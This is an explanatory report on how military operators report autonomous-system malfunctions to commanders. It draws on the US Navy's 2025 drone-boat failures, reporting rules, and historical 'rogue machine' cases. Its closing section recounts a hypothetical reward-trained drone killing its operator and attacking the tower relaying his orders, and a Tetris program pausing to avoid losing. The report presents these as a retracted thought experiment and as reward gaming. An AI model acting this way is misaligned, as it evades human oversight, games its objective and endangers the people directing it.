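# How Military Operators Report Problems with Autonomous Systems to Their Commanders, and Why the Reports Fail

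## Who stands between an autonomous system and its commander?

Armed forces use a growing number of boats, aircraft and vehicles that choose some of their own actions once a person has activated them. Commanders seldom watch these autonomous systems directly, so they usually learn of unexpected behaviour from someone else's report. Suppose one of six uncrewed patrol boats turns out of formation and heads for a fishing harbour. Its operator sees the turn on a screen, orders the boat back and gets no answer. At its present speed, the boat will reach the harbour in eleven minutes. The commander, two decks away, hears that it "isn't responding" and has to choose whether to wait, recall the other five, warn the harbour or have a crew disable the boat by force.

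The operator supervises or controls the machine and sees its behaviour first. Operators may work at a console, in the field beside the machine, or in the cockpit of another aircraft. The operator usually calls a watch officer, who runs the operations room for a shift and is taking other calls at the same time. The commander has the authority to continue, stop or change the operation. The commander's superiors, known as higher headquarters, want to hear quickly about anything serious and can overrule the commander's decisions.

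The people who understand the software best are often the manufacturer's engineers, who are outside this chain of command. An engineer can tell the operator that last week's update changed the boat's steering, but cannot give orders. The US *Navy and Marine Corps Safety Investigation and Reporting Manual* (2021) covers contractors only when government personnel supervise them directly. An engineer watching a data feed from the company's office could therefore recognise a fault before anyone aboard and have no duty under the manual to report it, although a contract may impose its own duties.

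### Automated, remotely piloted and autonomous

An automated system carries out a set procedure. A familiar example is an autopilot holding an aircraft at a chosen height, which *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) lists among the machines that the US military has long used under human supervision. A remotely piloted system is steered by a person elsewhere, as when the crew of the US Air Force's MQ-9A drone fly it from the ground. An autonomous system chooses some of its own actions after activation. Under the Air Force's Skyborg programme, according to *Trusted Partners*, cheap autonomous drones were to fly as partners to crewed fighters. This general idea is called the "loyal wingman". *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) describes a version in which a pilot flies their own aircraft while setting tasks for a handful of uncrewed ones,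 which can fly ahead to scout, jam, strike or draw fire.

Real machines mix the three. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, treats autonomy as depending on whom a machine is independent from and what it does independently. Its example is space hardware that puts itself into a "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions, and is highly autonomous in that one respect. Similarly, a remotely piloted drone that loses its radio or satellite connection, a state operators call lost link, follows preset instructions with nobody steering. So an operator who reports that "the drone turned by itself" could be describing any of the three kinds of machine, working as designed.

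Military writers call the pairing of people with such machines human-machine teaming. Nurkin and Siegel define it by four elements: the human, the machine, their interaction and the interface through which they interact. The National Academies emphasize interdependence, so a soldier and a helmet are not a team, because the dependence runs only one way. A human-machine team, then, is a set of people and machines that depend on each other to carry out one task.

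The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that calling a machine a teammate would mislead users about what designers can deliver, and that a name such as "supertool" makes it clearer that the human stays in control. A National Academies committee kept the teammate metaphor because it sets a standard to build towards, but conceded that the AI of the time fell well short of a good teammate. It added that team members need not be equal in authority or ability. The metaphor matters for reports because an operator who thinks of an autonomous boat as a teammate can easily describe its faults as if it were a person ("it refused", "it ignored me"), and a commander learns very little about the boat from such a description.

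### Three links

A decision about the stray boat depends on three links: machine to operator, operator to commander, and commander back to operator.

The machine sends data, such as position, speed, engine state and perhaps video, over a radio connection to a display. The operator sees what the designers chose to show, after any delay in the connection. NASA researchers, whom the National Academies cite, hold that people working with autonomous machines need to know what the automation is doing and why. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier driving in a partly uncrewed convoy who needs to know what the system will do if it meets an obstacle. Engineers must include this information in the original requirements and then build the system to provide it. Otherwise, the operator cannot pass it on to the commander.

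The operator reduces a screenful of readings to a spoken sentence or two while also trying to get the boat back, and the watch officer may reword the report when passing it to the commander. The report can mix what the operator saw (the boat turned east at 14:06) with what the operator concluded (it has lost its connection). The commander cannot see the screen and so cannot easily separate the two.

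The commander's order then has to fit what the operator can do. "Stop the boat" could mean cutting the engine, holding position, returning to port or ramming it with another vessel. If the boat is not accepting commands, only ramming is still possible, and the commander will know that only if someone has told them.

### What the operator may be unsure of

Behind "it isn't responding" there can be four separate gaps in the operator's knowledge.

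1. What the system is doing. The position on the screen may be a minute old, or the boat's compass may be wrong.
2. Why it is doing it. A jammed rudder, a bad chart, a software error and enemy interference can all produce the same turn.
3. What it will do next. It might halt at the harbour mouth because its programmed area ends there, or carry on in.
4. Whether anyone can stop it. The operator has tried one command. There may be a separate emergency shut-off that nobody has tried yet.

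An operator can be certain that a system is failing without knowing why. After an MQ-9A mishap on 31 August 2025, US Air Force investigators found that a chafed wire inside the fuel control unit had stopped it from regulating fuel flow, which starved the engine. A crew can notice an engine losing power long before anyone finds a chafed wire. That aircraft was remotely piloted, and its fault was mechanical. When software picks the route, the operator also has to consider whether the software chose badly.

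US policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and a NATO working group has tried to define what meaningful human control requires. In the group's account, summarised by the National Academies, Boardman and Butcher (2019) say that the person must have freedom of choice, be able to affect the system's behaviour, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict what the system will do. These conditions cover three of the four gaps, but not the cause of a fault. A commander who learns that the emergency shut-off works can probably leave the cause to others for the next eleven minutes, but needs to know it when deciding what to do with the other five boats. A jammed rudder affects only one boat, whereas a software error may be in all six and could prevent the operation from continuing.

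### Reports due within minutes

While the commander is deciding, higher headquarters must also be told. US forces do this through OPREP-3, a system of urgent operational reports with code words that show how far up the chain of command each report must go. It covers events of every kind, from aircraft accidents to suspected sabotage, and was not designed specifically for autonomous systems. Each report is normally sent twice, once by a channel where the receiver acknowledges it immediately, such as a telephone or a chat room, and again in writing. The deadlines below come from the Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026), which took effect on 1 July, and the US Marine Corps' *Operations Event/Incident Report (OPREP-3) Reporting* (2013).

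| Report | Who it is for | Voice or chat | Written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| PINNACLE NUCFLASH (risk of nuclear war) | Secretary of War, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| PINNACLE (national-level interest) | Secretary of War, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| BEELINE (Air Force or Space Force interest) | Air Force secretary, service chiefs | 30 minutes | 1 hour after acknowledgement |
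| Commander's Critical Information Requirement (same services, less pressing) | Air Force secretary, service chiefs | 30 minutes | 4 hours after acknowledgement |
| Marine Corps Serious Incident Report | Commandant of the Marine Corps | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| Navy Blue | Chief of Naval Operations | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Army OPREP-3 | Army chief of staff | Immediately | 12 or 24 hours |

The Navy and Army rows come from a thirteen-year-old Marine Corps order. Its official catalogue entry, the US Marine Corps' *MCO 3504.2A* (2013), still marks it as current. The Navy restricts its own instruction to authorised users, according to the US Navy and Marine Corps safety manual, so outsiders cannot check whether the five-minute figure still applies. This matters because the Navy's drone boats failed in tests in 2025.

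In the Air Force, the wing or base commander is responsible for the report, and command-post staff usually send it. According to Semper Admin Portal's *Operations Event Incident Reporting*, an online guide to Marine paperwork, the most serious Marine reports require the watch officer to place the call, the commander to judge whether the event is of national interest, and the operations staff to write the message.

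Both services put speed ahead of completeness. The Department of the Air Force forbids units to delay a first report to gather more information. The US Marine Corps asks at minimum for the date, time, place, people or units involved and a general description, but not the cause. The Marine format for the later written message includes whether alcohol played a part and whether a driver wore a seat belt, but it has no line for the software version, the control mode or the state of the radio link. An author who thinks of these details can add them in the free text.

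Later messages can add what a first report lacked. Air Force units send follow-ups with new facts, corrected copies when they find an error, and an upgraded report when the event proves more serious than it first appeared. If seven days pass and no one can get more information, the unit sends a final report. The service's watch centre then closes the matter or grants an extension, so an operational report can close with the cause still unknown.

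The two services also measure their reporting deadlines from different points. The Air Force counts from the incident, while the Marine order lets a unit count from when it learns of the incident. If a drone strays during a twenty-minute gap in its connection, the Air Force's fifteen minutes for a PINNACLE report can run out before the operator knows there is anything to report.

All of these rules cover reporting from the commander upwards. Neither instruction sets a format or a deadline for what the operator tells the commander, and the Air Force lets local commanders develop procedures for getting information quickly. The eleven-minute decision therefore depends on a conversation shaped by local procedure and habit.

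### Reports that take days or weeks

Safety reports go to different readers and are meant to identify causes. The services call an accident that causes damage or injury a mishap, and a condition that could lead to one a hazard. A near miss counts as a hazard. The US Navy and Marine Corps require units to enter all of these in one database, Risk Management Information, where safety staff can compare them. That rule excludes events involving naval aircraft, which fall under a separate Navy safety manual that expressly covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. A stray boat and a stray drone therefore fall under different manuals, even if the same software error caused both events. The Department of the Air Force has its own safety instruction, which applies to commanders and supervisors at every level as well as to safety staff.

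The US Marine Corps' *Aviation Mishap Reporting* gives the full reporting sequence for the most serious aviation mishaps, those that involve a death, a permanent total disability or at least $2.5 million of damage. The unit calls the Marine Corps Operations Center within 30 minutes and the Naval Safety Center within an hour. It files an initial safety notification within four hours, or twelve in a combat zone, and sends the serious-incident message within six hours. The safety investigation report, which would normally give a cause, is due within 30 days unless the investigators get an extension. Some of these details may be out of date, because the page still names a web system that, according to the Semper Admin Portal, Risk Management Information has replaced.

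Equipment faults also go through other channels. Naval aviation handles them partly through its maintenance programme, and the Marine Corps has a separate order for malfunctions and defects in ground ammunition. These reports go mostly to the people who maintain and supply the equipment, who may never hear what the commander heard.

Suppose the stray boat halts fifty metres short of the harbour wall and starts accepting commands again. Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. The Marine Corps' thresholds for an urgent report include a death, $200,000 of damage, likely attention from officials or the press, and anything else the commander judges significant. The order also tells units to report when in doubt, but a busy commander might reasonably have no doubt and send nothing. Logging the near miss then falls to somebody who still has five other boats to run.

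## What were commanders told when the US Navy's drone boats failed in 2025?

In May 2025, the US Navy's autonomous boats stopped in the middle of an exercise, and personnel spent the night towing them in. In June, an autonomous boat under tow accelerated and capsized the vessel pulling it. In July, one boat stalled and another ran over its bow. Journalists, one book and a few brief official statements describe these failures, but they say much more about what the boats did than about what anyone told a commander. The clearest example of a report going up the chain of command is a written warning from four sailors after the May exercise.

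### May: the boats that stopped

The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) made the May exercise public on 27 November, about six months later. According to the excerpt in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when they "rejected their inputs" and automatically idled. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence start-up Anduril. The Daily Upside's summary of the story, *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, says over a dozen idled, so some of the 30 may have kept working.

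Designers often make a machine stop when it cannot follow its commands, because a stationary boat is usually safer than a runaway one. In this exercise, the stationary boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and towing them to shore took until nine the next morning. A commander who heard only that the boats had idled might reasonably have thought the danger was over.

The sailors put their warning in a routine follow-up report, which the Journal viewed. They wrote of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations, and contracting performer misguidances", and named Anduril as the performer, or contractor. The Journal took the last phrase to mean that company representatives had misguided the military. The sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. The Journal called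 such comments unusual for such a report.

This is better evidence than an anonymous recollection, because the sailors wrote it for the Navy and not for a reporter. It also gave a commander reason to stop using that configuration until someone had fixed and checked it. But the quoted words do not identify any specific violation. A commander would have had to ask the sailors whether they meant an unsecured radio, a launch too close to a crewed vessel or something else.

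The passage in Law in Action does not date the sailors' report or name the officers who received it. If the report reached senior officers quickly, they read about possible deaths shortly before the June accident, in which a man ended up in the water beside a runaway boat. But acting on the warning would probably not have prevented that accident, because the boat ran another company's software and investigators traced the accident to a mistaken command.

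### June: three minutes in the harbour

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) gives the fullest account of the June accident. Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reprints the passage. Kraus (2026) reviewed the book for the website Lawfare in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*.

The test was part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme begun in 2023 to acquire thousands of aerial and maritime drones. Replicator's delivery deadline was less than two months away. The boats, 16-foot Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs) built by BlackSea Technologies, gathered at Channel Islands Harbor Marina, a mile north of the naval base at Port Hueneme in California. The test was mostly about their software. Some ran an autonomous operating system from the defence contractor L3Harris, and others ran Anduril's.

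The boats left the harbour with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off, while crewed support vessels towed them. Nobody was supposed to enable the autonomy software until the boats were suitably far out to sea, though Manson gives no distance. A safety lock was meant to keep each boat from switching into autonomy mode too early, but an operator on the dock could disable the lock remotely by sending the boat a message.

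One boat running L3Harris software lurched forward while under tow. Its autonomy mode had come on, which required it to stay at least 80 metres from every other object. It sped off with the line attached, alternately accelerating and slowing, then swung from side to side in front of the towboat. The line was presumably shorter than 80 metres, so the boat could not get far enough from the towboat, which may explain some of the erratic movement.

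The towboat's captain could not take control of the drone. Its movements capsized his vessel and threw him into the water. The drone then turned and drove back towards the overturned boat at speed, the opposite of what an 80-metre rule should produce. Manson writes that the reasons remain unclear. A captain towing another GARC saw what was happening and put his vessel between the drone and the overturned boat. A third towboat pulled the man out about three minutes after the drone first moved.

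DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the first news report of the accident, describes the rescue differently. A spokesperson for Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR) said that emergency responders recovered the man, who declined medical attention. Unnamed sources told the outlet that the Navy had urgently asked the Coast Guard and the local harbour patrol for help. Both descriptions of the rescue could be true if the responders took over from the third towboat.

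#### What the people at the harbour knew

The two captains could see the boat moving but probably could not tell what mode it was in. Engineers later changed the boats to display their mode prominently, which suggests it had been hard to see. The operator on the dock had accidentally sent the message that disabled the lock, and so may not have connected the message with the boat's behaviour.

What the commander understood at the time is unknown. Manson's passage does not mention a commander, and neither it nor DefenseScoop's article quotes any radio call or message from those three minutes. The phrase "gone rogue" in the passage is Manson's own narration, so it is not evidence that anyone at the harbour used it.

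The Navy ended the test early and, according to NAVWAR, immediately held a safety stand-down, in which everyone involved stops work to review safety. This is only a partial clue to what commanders were told, because a commander can order a stand-down without knowing what caused the failure.

The emergency lasted three minutes, too short for an order from above to make much difference. The Navy's most urgent listed report allows five minutes for the first call, and the second captain did not wait for instructions. Commanders did need a good report to decide what to do about the other GARCs, at least one of which was under tow behind a crewed vessel. If someone on the dock could unlock any of them by mistake, every towing captain was at risk, and a commander would not have learned this from hearing that a drone had gone rogue.

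#### How long the cause took to find

NAVWAR had a preliminary explanation by the following week. When DefenseScoop asked whether the mistaken command came from a person or a technical malfunction, NAVWAR's spokesperson did not reply. In August, Reuters published a longer investigation, which TRT World carried in full. Reuters attributed its broader explanation to one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter. Manson writes that a safety investigation "soon" found the cause, but gives no date.

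| When it became public | Who gave the explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The week after the accident | NAVWAR spokesperson, to DefenseScoop | An "inadvertent command" turned the engine on |
| August 2025 | One unnamed person, in the Reuters report on TRT World | Software failures and human error, including poor communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software |
| 2026 | Manson, describing the safety investigation, in the passage on Isegoria | An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that disabled the safety lock |

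These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different repairs. A command that started the engine suggests a problem with the engine controls. Poor communication between two sets of software could affect every boat that combines them. If a message was sent from the dock by mistake, the boats need a better lock to keep such messages from taking effect.

Manson also does not explain how the autonomy mode turned on, writing only that it "somehow" had. Disabling a lock normally allows a change of mode but does not cause one. A further command or a software fault may have turned the mode on, which would fit what the unnamed person told Reuters.

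After the investigation, rival companies began to share safety lessons, and engineers added a physical button to the boats to block accidental commands. The button addresses the mistake on the dock, and the mode display addresses the captains' uncertainty about the mode. Manson does not mention any new way for a towing captain to shut down the boat behind him.

### July: one boat stalls and another hits it

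The July test was meant to show off the Pentagon's leading autonomous boats. According to Reuters, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, which two sources verified. The landscape and the markings on one boat also matched other images.

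The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat by eye as a Corsair, made by BlackSea's competitor Saronic, and the moving one as a GARC. In the video, the GARC approaches at high speed, hits a wave, rides over the Corsair's foredeck and appears to continue on its course. The video cannot show whether the GARC's software failed to detect the Corsair, detected it too late or was following a person's command.

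The officials already knew that the Corsair had stalled. The danger came from the GARC, which was still moving. Neither outlet reports whether anyone told the GARC's operators about the stalled boat or tried to halt the GARC. As in May, a stationary boat had become an obstacle. "One boat has stalled" is an accurate report, but it would have been more useful to a commander if it had also given the boat's position and listed what was still under way nearby.

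Reuters's unnamed source blamed the July collision, like the June capsizing, on a mix of software failures and human error. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause. Neither outlet's report includes an official explanation of the collision.

### What the Navy and the companies said in public

The Navy told the Journal that personnel had handled the May exercise safely. The Navy's and the sailors' accounts could both be true, because the Navy was describing how the exercise turned out and the sailors were describing what could happen if the same software configuration went to sea again. But a commander who had only the Navy's statement would have had no reason to change anything.

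In June, the month of the capsizing, the acting chief of naval operations, Admiral Jim Kilby, visited BlackSea. In remarks published by the US Navy, he predicted that such boats would play "a critical role in the future of naval warfare". He was talking about their long-term value, so his praise does not show what, if anything, he had heard about the failed tests. When Reuters asked about the tests, a Pentagon spokesperson described them as part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry".

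Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises the company's long reply to the press coverage. Anduril acknowledged that "we do fail … a lot" but said that the reported incidents were a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year. It said that in one case, apparently the May exercise, a software fault left several boats needing a tow to shore, and that it fixed the fault before testing resumed. It argued that exercises combining systems built on different assumptions are the right place for such problems to appear. It complained that the stories left out context and repeated the same factual errors.

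Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, that established contractors wanted to knock the company down and would "fight dirty". Rivals may well have encouraged some of the stories, but the harshest criticism of the May exercise came from sailors who took part in it.

The company's main argument is reasonable, because tests exist to find faults and a developer that never had a failed test would probably be testing too gently. Albergotti similarly writes that if failed tests are the worst criticism of Anduril, the company is doing very well. But the sailors also alleged continuing safety violations and misguidance by the contractor, and Chomsky's summary includes no answer to either charge. It also leaves open whether anyone outside the company vetted the repair, as the sailors had asked.

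Toby Magsig, who oversees L3Harris's autonomous software, also defended its product, telling Reuters that the company "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its system. A spokesperson later told Manson that the operator who caused the June accident did not work for L3Harris. Even if that is right, one mistaken message could still unlock a boat while it was tied to a crewed vessel. A physical button was later added, which suggests that someone thought the design was part of the problem.

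### What happened to the programme

Two unnamed people told Reuters, in a report carried by TRT World, that some time after the July collision the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. The unit is the Pentagon office that had acquired technology for the tests. L3Harris referred questions about the contract to the unit, which declined to comment. Nobody has confirmed on the record that the accidents led to the pause, although the timing makes a connection plausible.

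Four unnamed people also told Reuters that the Navy office that buys drone boats was under review after a series of setbacks and might be restructured or closed. Three others said that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steven Feinberg questioned Navy officials in July about what their autonomous vessels could do and was unimpressed by some of the answers.

The office was in trouble before the June and July accidents. In April 2025 it praised a software demonstration on LinkedIn, and Colin Carroll, then Feinberg's chief of staff, replied publicly that he had a feeling changes were coming. The Maritime Executive reports that the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, was removed in May. The Navy said it dismissed him because it had lost confidence in his leadership after its inspector general upheld a complaint against him. Reuters does not link that complaint to the boats.

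According to Manson, Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its August deadline, far short of its original goal of thousands. Funding for drone boats still kept growing. Congress had approved almost $5 billion for autonomous vessels in July, the month of the collision.

The Navy reorganised its drone-boat work in December 2025, setting up an office for robotic and autonomous systems under Rebecca Gassler. She and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the director of surface warfare, appeared before a Senate subcommittee the following April. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026), opens with statements from two senators and both witnesses, none of which mentions the accidents of 2025. The subcommittee's chairman, Rick Scott, said his main worry was that some admirals were opposing innovation. Gassler told him that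 "the constraint is no longer engineering" and that the difficulty now was adopting new technology fast enough.

She also said the Navy had cancelled the Modular Attack Surface Craft, a programme for larger drone vessels, because it would have required another 12 to 18 months of prototyping and the Navy preferred to buy vessels that companies had already developed. Some other boats it bought recently had arrived in less than a week. Buying finished boats may avoid some of the faults of early prototypes, but quick delivery leaves crews less time to find a bad software configuration before they depend on the boats.

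Trinque testified that drone boats need trained professional sailors and would belong to squadrons within the Navy's normal chain of command. This should make it clearer whom an operator calls when a boat malfunctions. But Gassler described new contracts under which companies operate boats for the Navy, some of them in support of the US campaign against Iran. An operator employed by a company may have to report a fault to both the employer and a naval officer, whose interests can differ.

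Both of the designs that collided in July 2025 have since been used in war. Mail.ru's *США начали использовать беспилотные катера в войне с Ираном*, a Russian summary of a Reuters report, says the Pentagon reported that GARCs had spent more than 450 hours at sea in the Iran war but did not disclose their missions. In July 2026, US Central Command used three Corsairs to strike a naval maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas in Iran. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that the military called the strike the first American use of sea drones in combat.

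On 17 July, a GARC with an explosive warhead blew a hole in the side of a decommissioned ship, the USS Peleliu, during an exercise off Hawaii. Manson writes that thirteen months earlier, Replicator's creators had not been comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) says the unit that carried out the attack includes the Navy's first enlisted robotics specialists. It also cites a report by the US Naval Institute's news service that the Navy did not control the Corsair used at Bandar Abbas. The Navy's lessons from 2025 would therefore have had to reach another organisation for that boat's operators to benefit from them.

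## What can "it has gone rogue" mean, and can the operator tell?

An operator who says that a boat "has gone rogue" is telling the commander that it is acting against the operator's wishes, but not why. Manson used the phrase for the boat that capsized its towboat in June 2025, an accident that investigators traced to a mistaken message from the dock. The phrase could also describe a boat with a jammed throttle or one under enemy control, and a commander would have to respond to each differently.

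The patrol boat in the opening example has left formation, is heading for a fishing harbour and has not obeyed an order to return. At least seven causes could produce what the operator sees.

### Seven causes of the same turn

The table follows from how such boats generally work. A real crew would have to adapt it to its own machine.

| Cause | What the operator sees | What would distinguish it | What the commander should do |
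|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link, then preset instructions | The data on the screen freezes, while radar shows the boat on a steady new course | The course matches the lost-link plan that the crew loaded before launch | Clear the boat's route and restore the link; disable the boat only if the route itself is dangerous |
| Wrong setting | The boat reports that it is healthy and follows a neat course to the wrong place | The waypoints or mode in its settings match what it is doing | Have a second person correct the entry, then check the other boats for the same mistake |
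| Mechanical fault | The boat acknowledges commands, but its heading or speed does not change | The rudder's measured position differs from the position the software ordered | Warn the harbour and send a crew; the other boats can probably continue |
| Software fault | The boat rejects commands, restarts or shows error messages | Other boats with the same software fail in the same conditions | Stop every boat that runs that version |
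| Bad sensor data | The boat seems to be on course on the screen, but a lookout sees it somewhere else | An independent sensor disagrees with the boat's own | Rely on the independent sensor, and halt tasks that depend on the bad one |
| Hostile interference | Any of the above | Nearby units have trouble at the same time, or the log contains commands that no operator sent | Warn other units and higher headquarters, change channels, save the logs |
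| Assigned goal pursued in an unwanted way | The boat works well and does something that serves its task, such as cutting through the harbour to keep a suspect vessel in view | The behaviour changes when the operator changes the task or adds a boundary | Change the task for every boat that has it; repeating the old order may achieve nothing |

Some of these checks take less than a minute. The operator can compare the boat's course with the lost-link plan, ask a lookout where the boat is, or send a harmless command to one of the other five boats. Other checks, such as searching the log for commands that nobody sent, may take an engineer several hours. With eleven minutes left, the operator will probably finish the quick checks and still be unsure of the cause.

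Hostile interference is particularly hard to identify because it can look like the other causes. Jamming cuts the link, false satellite signals corrupt the boat's position data, and an intruder who blocks commands makes the boat behave very much as it would with a software fault. Causes can also combine, as when a boat loses its link and then follows preset instructions that somebody entered wrongly.

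A pattern across several machines can be more useful to an operator than anything one machine does. In February 2007, six American F-22 fighters were crossing the Pacific when their navigation, fuel systems and some of their communications failed at the international date line. Citing a retired general's interview with CNN, Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, concludes that some of the aircraft's code apparently could not handle the change of date. The same part seldom breaks on six aircraft at the same moment, so a pilot who reported that all six had failed on crossing the line would have pointed the commander towards software long before anyone had found the error. The F-22s had pilots aboard and were not autonomous, but the same reasoning applies to a group of autonomous boats.

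A stop command can leave the operator in doubt. *Characterizing Interaction Uncertainty in Human-Machine Teams* (Wenskovitch, Fallon et al., 2024) proposes the term "interaction uncertainty" for doubt that arises in two-way communication between people and machines. If the operator orders the stray boat to stop and gets no answer, the order may not have arrived, the boat may have been unable to carry it out, or the boat may already be stopping and only its acknowledgement was lost. A report that the boat isn't answering therefore doesn't establish that it isn't slowing down, which the operator could check within seconds from a radar reading of its speed.

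Whether an operator can make such checks depends largely on the system's designers. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as Wood summarises it, requires systems to be understandable to operators, give feedback on what the system is doing, and have clear procedures for switching them on and off. It also calls for limits on where and how long a system operates, and protection against tampering. The towing captains in June 2025 probably could not tell whether the problem was a wrong mode or a broken throttle.

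### How one observation changes the odds

A commander can learn a lot from a single detail, as an invented example shows. Suppose a boat turns towards the harbour and, based on experience with these boats, the possible causes are a wrong setting (70%), a software fault (25%) or a hostile takeover (5%). The operator orders the boat to stop, and it keeps going.

A failure to stop on command is more likely under some explanations than others. A boat with a wrong waypoint will usually still obey a stop command, so suppose it fails to stop only 20% of the time, compared with 60% for a software fault and 90% for a takeover, since an intruder would want to block the command. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observation under that explanation, then divides each product by the total, here 0.335,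 to get the new probabilities.

| Cause | Before the stop command | Chance that the boat carries on | Product | After the stop command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting | 70% | 0.2 | 0.140 | about 42% |
| Software fault | 25% | 0.6 | 0.150 | about 45% |
| Hostile takeover | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 | about 13% |

A software fault is now the most likely explanation, slightly ahead of a wrong setting, and the chance of a takeover has more than doubled. The change matters most for the other five boats. If the wrong setting is in this boat alone, the chance of a cause that could spread to the others has risen from 30% to about 58%. A commander might reasonably let the five continue at 30% but recall them at 58%.

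Now suppose the operator says only that the boat has gone rogue. What the commander can infer depends on when operators use that word. If they are equally likely to use it for all three causes, it carries no information about the cause, and the commander's probabilities stay at 70%, 25% and 5%. A commander who takes "rogue" to mean that somebody has seized the boat may instead treat a 13% chance as a near certainty. In both cases, the commander hasn't been told that the operator ordered a stop and the boat carried on, which the operator knows and could say in five seconds.

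If the operator does this reasoning and reports only the conclusion, the report can mislead the commander, who may know things the operator does not. Suppose intelligence officers have just warned the commander about enemy electronic attacks in the area. The starting figures might then be 55% for a wrong setting, 25% for a software fault and 20% for a takeover. After the same failure to stop, they become 25%, 34% and 41%, which makes a takeover the most likely explanation. The operator's conclusion ("probably software") was reasonable given what the operator knew, but it would have misled the commander. Calling a takeover "possible" would not solve the problem either, because listeners interpret such words very differently.

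The example is simpler than a real emergency. It leaves out lost link, which an operator whose screen has frozen would have to add to the list. A boat that has lost its link would almost never obey a stop command. People in an operations room are unlikely to have reliable percentages, or time to multiply them, but the direction of each change is still useful. A failure to stop makes a wrong setting less likely, and a commander who hears about it can start asking about the other boats.

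### Three machines that "went rogue"

#### The SWORDS ground robot

In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. They were small tracked vehicles with machine guns, and soldiers steered them and fired the guns by remote control. In April 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for buying ground systems, told a robotics conference that the gun had started moving when it was not supposed to. Websites soon turned his remark into stories of robots aiming at their own troops.

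The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, replied that the robots had made three uncommanded movements, all in testing before the Army approved the design for use. It blamed a loose wire, a broken solder joint and a motor that overheated and shut down on a steep slope, which let the robot slide backwards. The company had an obvious interest in a harmless explanation, but the Army's robotics office also said that no such movements had happened in Iraq. On this account, all three causes were mechanical or electrical, in a robot that did not decide where to point its gun.

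Engineers call these events "uncommanded movement", which is a much better term than "rogue". From it, a commander learns that the machine moved and that nobody ordered it to, while the cause is left open. A soldier in front of the gun would have good reason to get out of the way whatever the cause.

#### The Fire Scout over Maryland

On 2 August 2010 a Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight from southern Maryland. It was programmed to return to the airfield if this happened, but it flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. Operators regained control after about half an hour and brought it back. The Navy attributed the helicopter's failure to follow its instructions to a software fault, and grounded its other Fire Scouts while it investigated.

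"Lost link" would have been an accurate but dangerously reassuring report, because a commander who knew the procedure would have expected the helicopter to turn for home. Anyone with a radar picture could see from its heading that something else was wrong. A useful report would have been that the link was lost and the aircraft was not returning as it should. That would have given the people guarding Washington's airspace a reason to prepare, and the Navy a reason to suspect the software in its other Fire Scouts.

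#### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone being trained to destroy air-defence missiles. The drone earned points for each kill, but its operator sometimes told it to hold fire. "It killed the operator", he said, because the operator was keeping it from its objective. He said that when the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone attacked the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

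The story spread round the world after the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published it on its blog, but the events it described had never happened. According to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled*, the society issued a correction in which Hamilton acknowledged that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force said that it had run no such simulation. But Wood quotes Hamilton as adding that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

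Experts disagreed about how plausible Hamilton's account was. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he did not think it could have happened as Hamilton described, and that the Pentagon's review process would have caught anything like it. Paul Scharre, who had helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, said that systems trained by reward often do surprising things, but rarely because they understand the situation and turn on their controllers. Usually they follow their instructions too literally or exploit a loophole in the scoring. His example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

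Scharre's explanation would be far more useful to a commander than "rogue". If a drone's reward is badly designed, the fault is in the reward, which its designers can rewrite, and not in any hostility towards the operator. Until they rewrite it, every drone with the same training may behave the same way, even those that have worked perfectly so far. Reassigning the operator or replacing one aircraft would not help.

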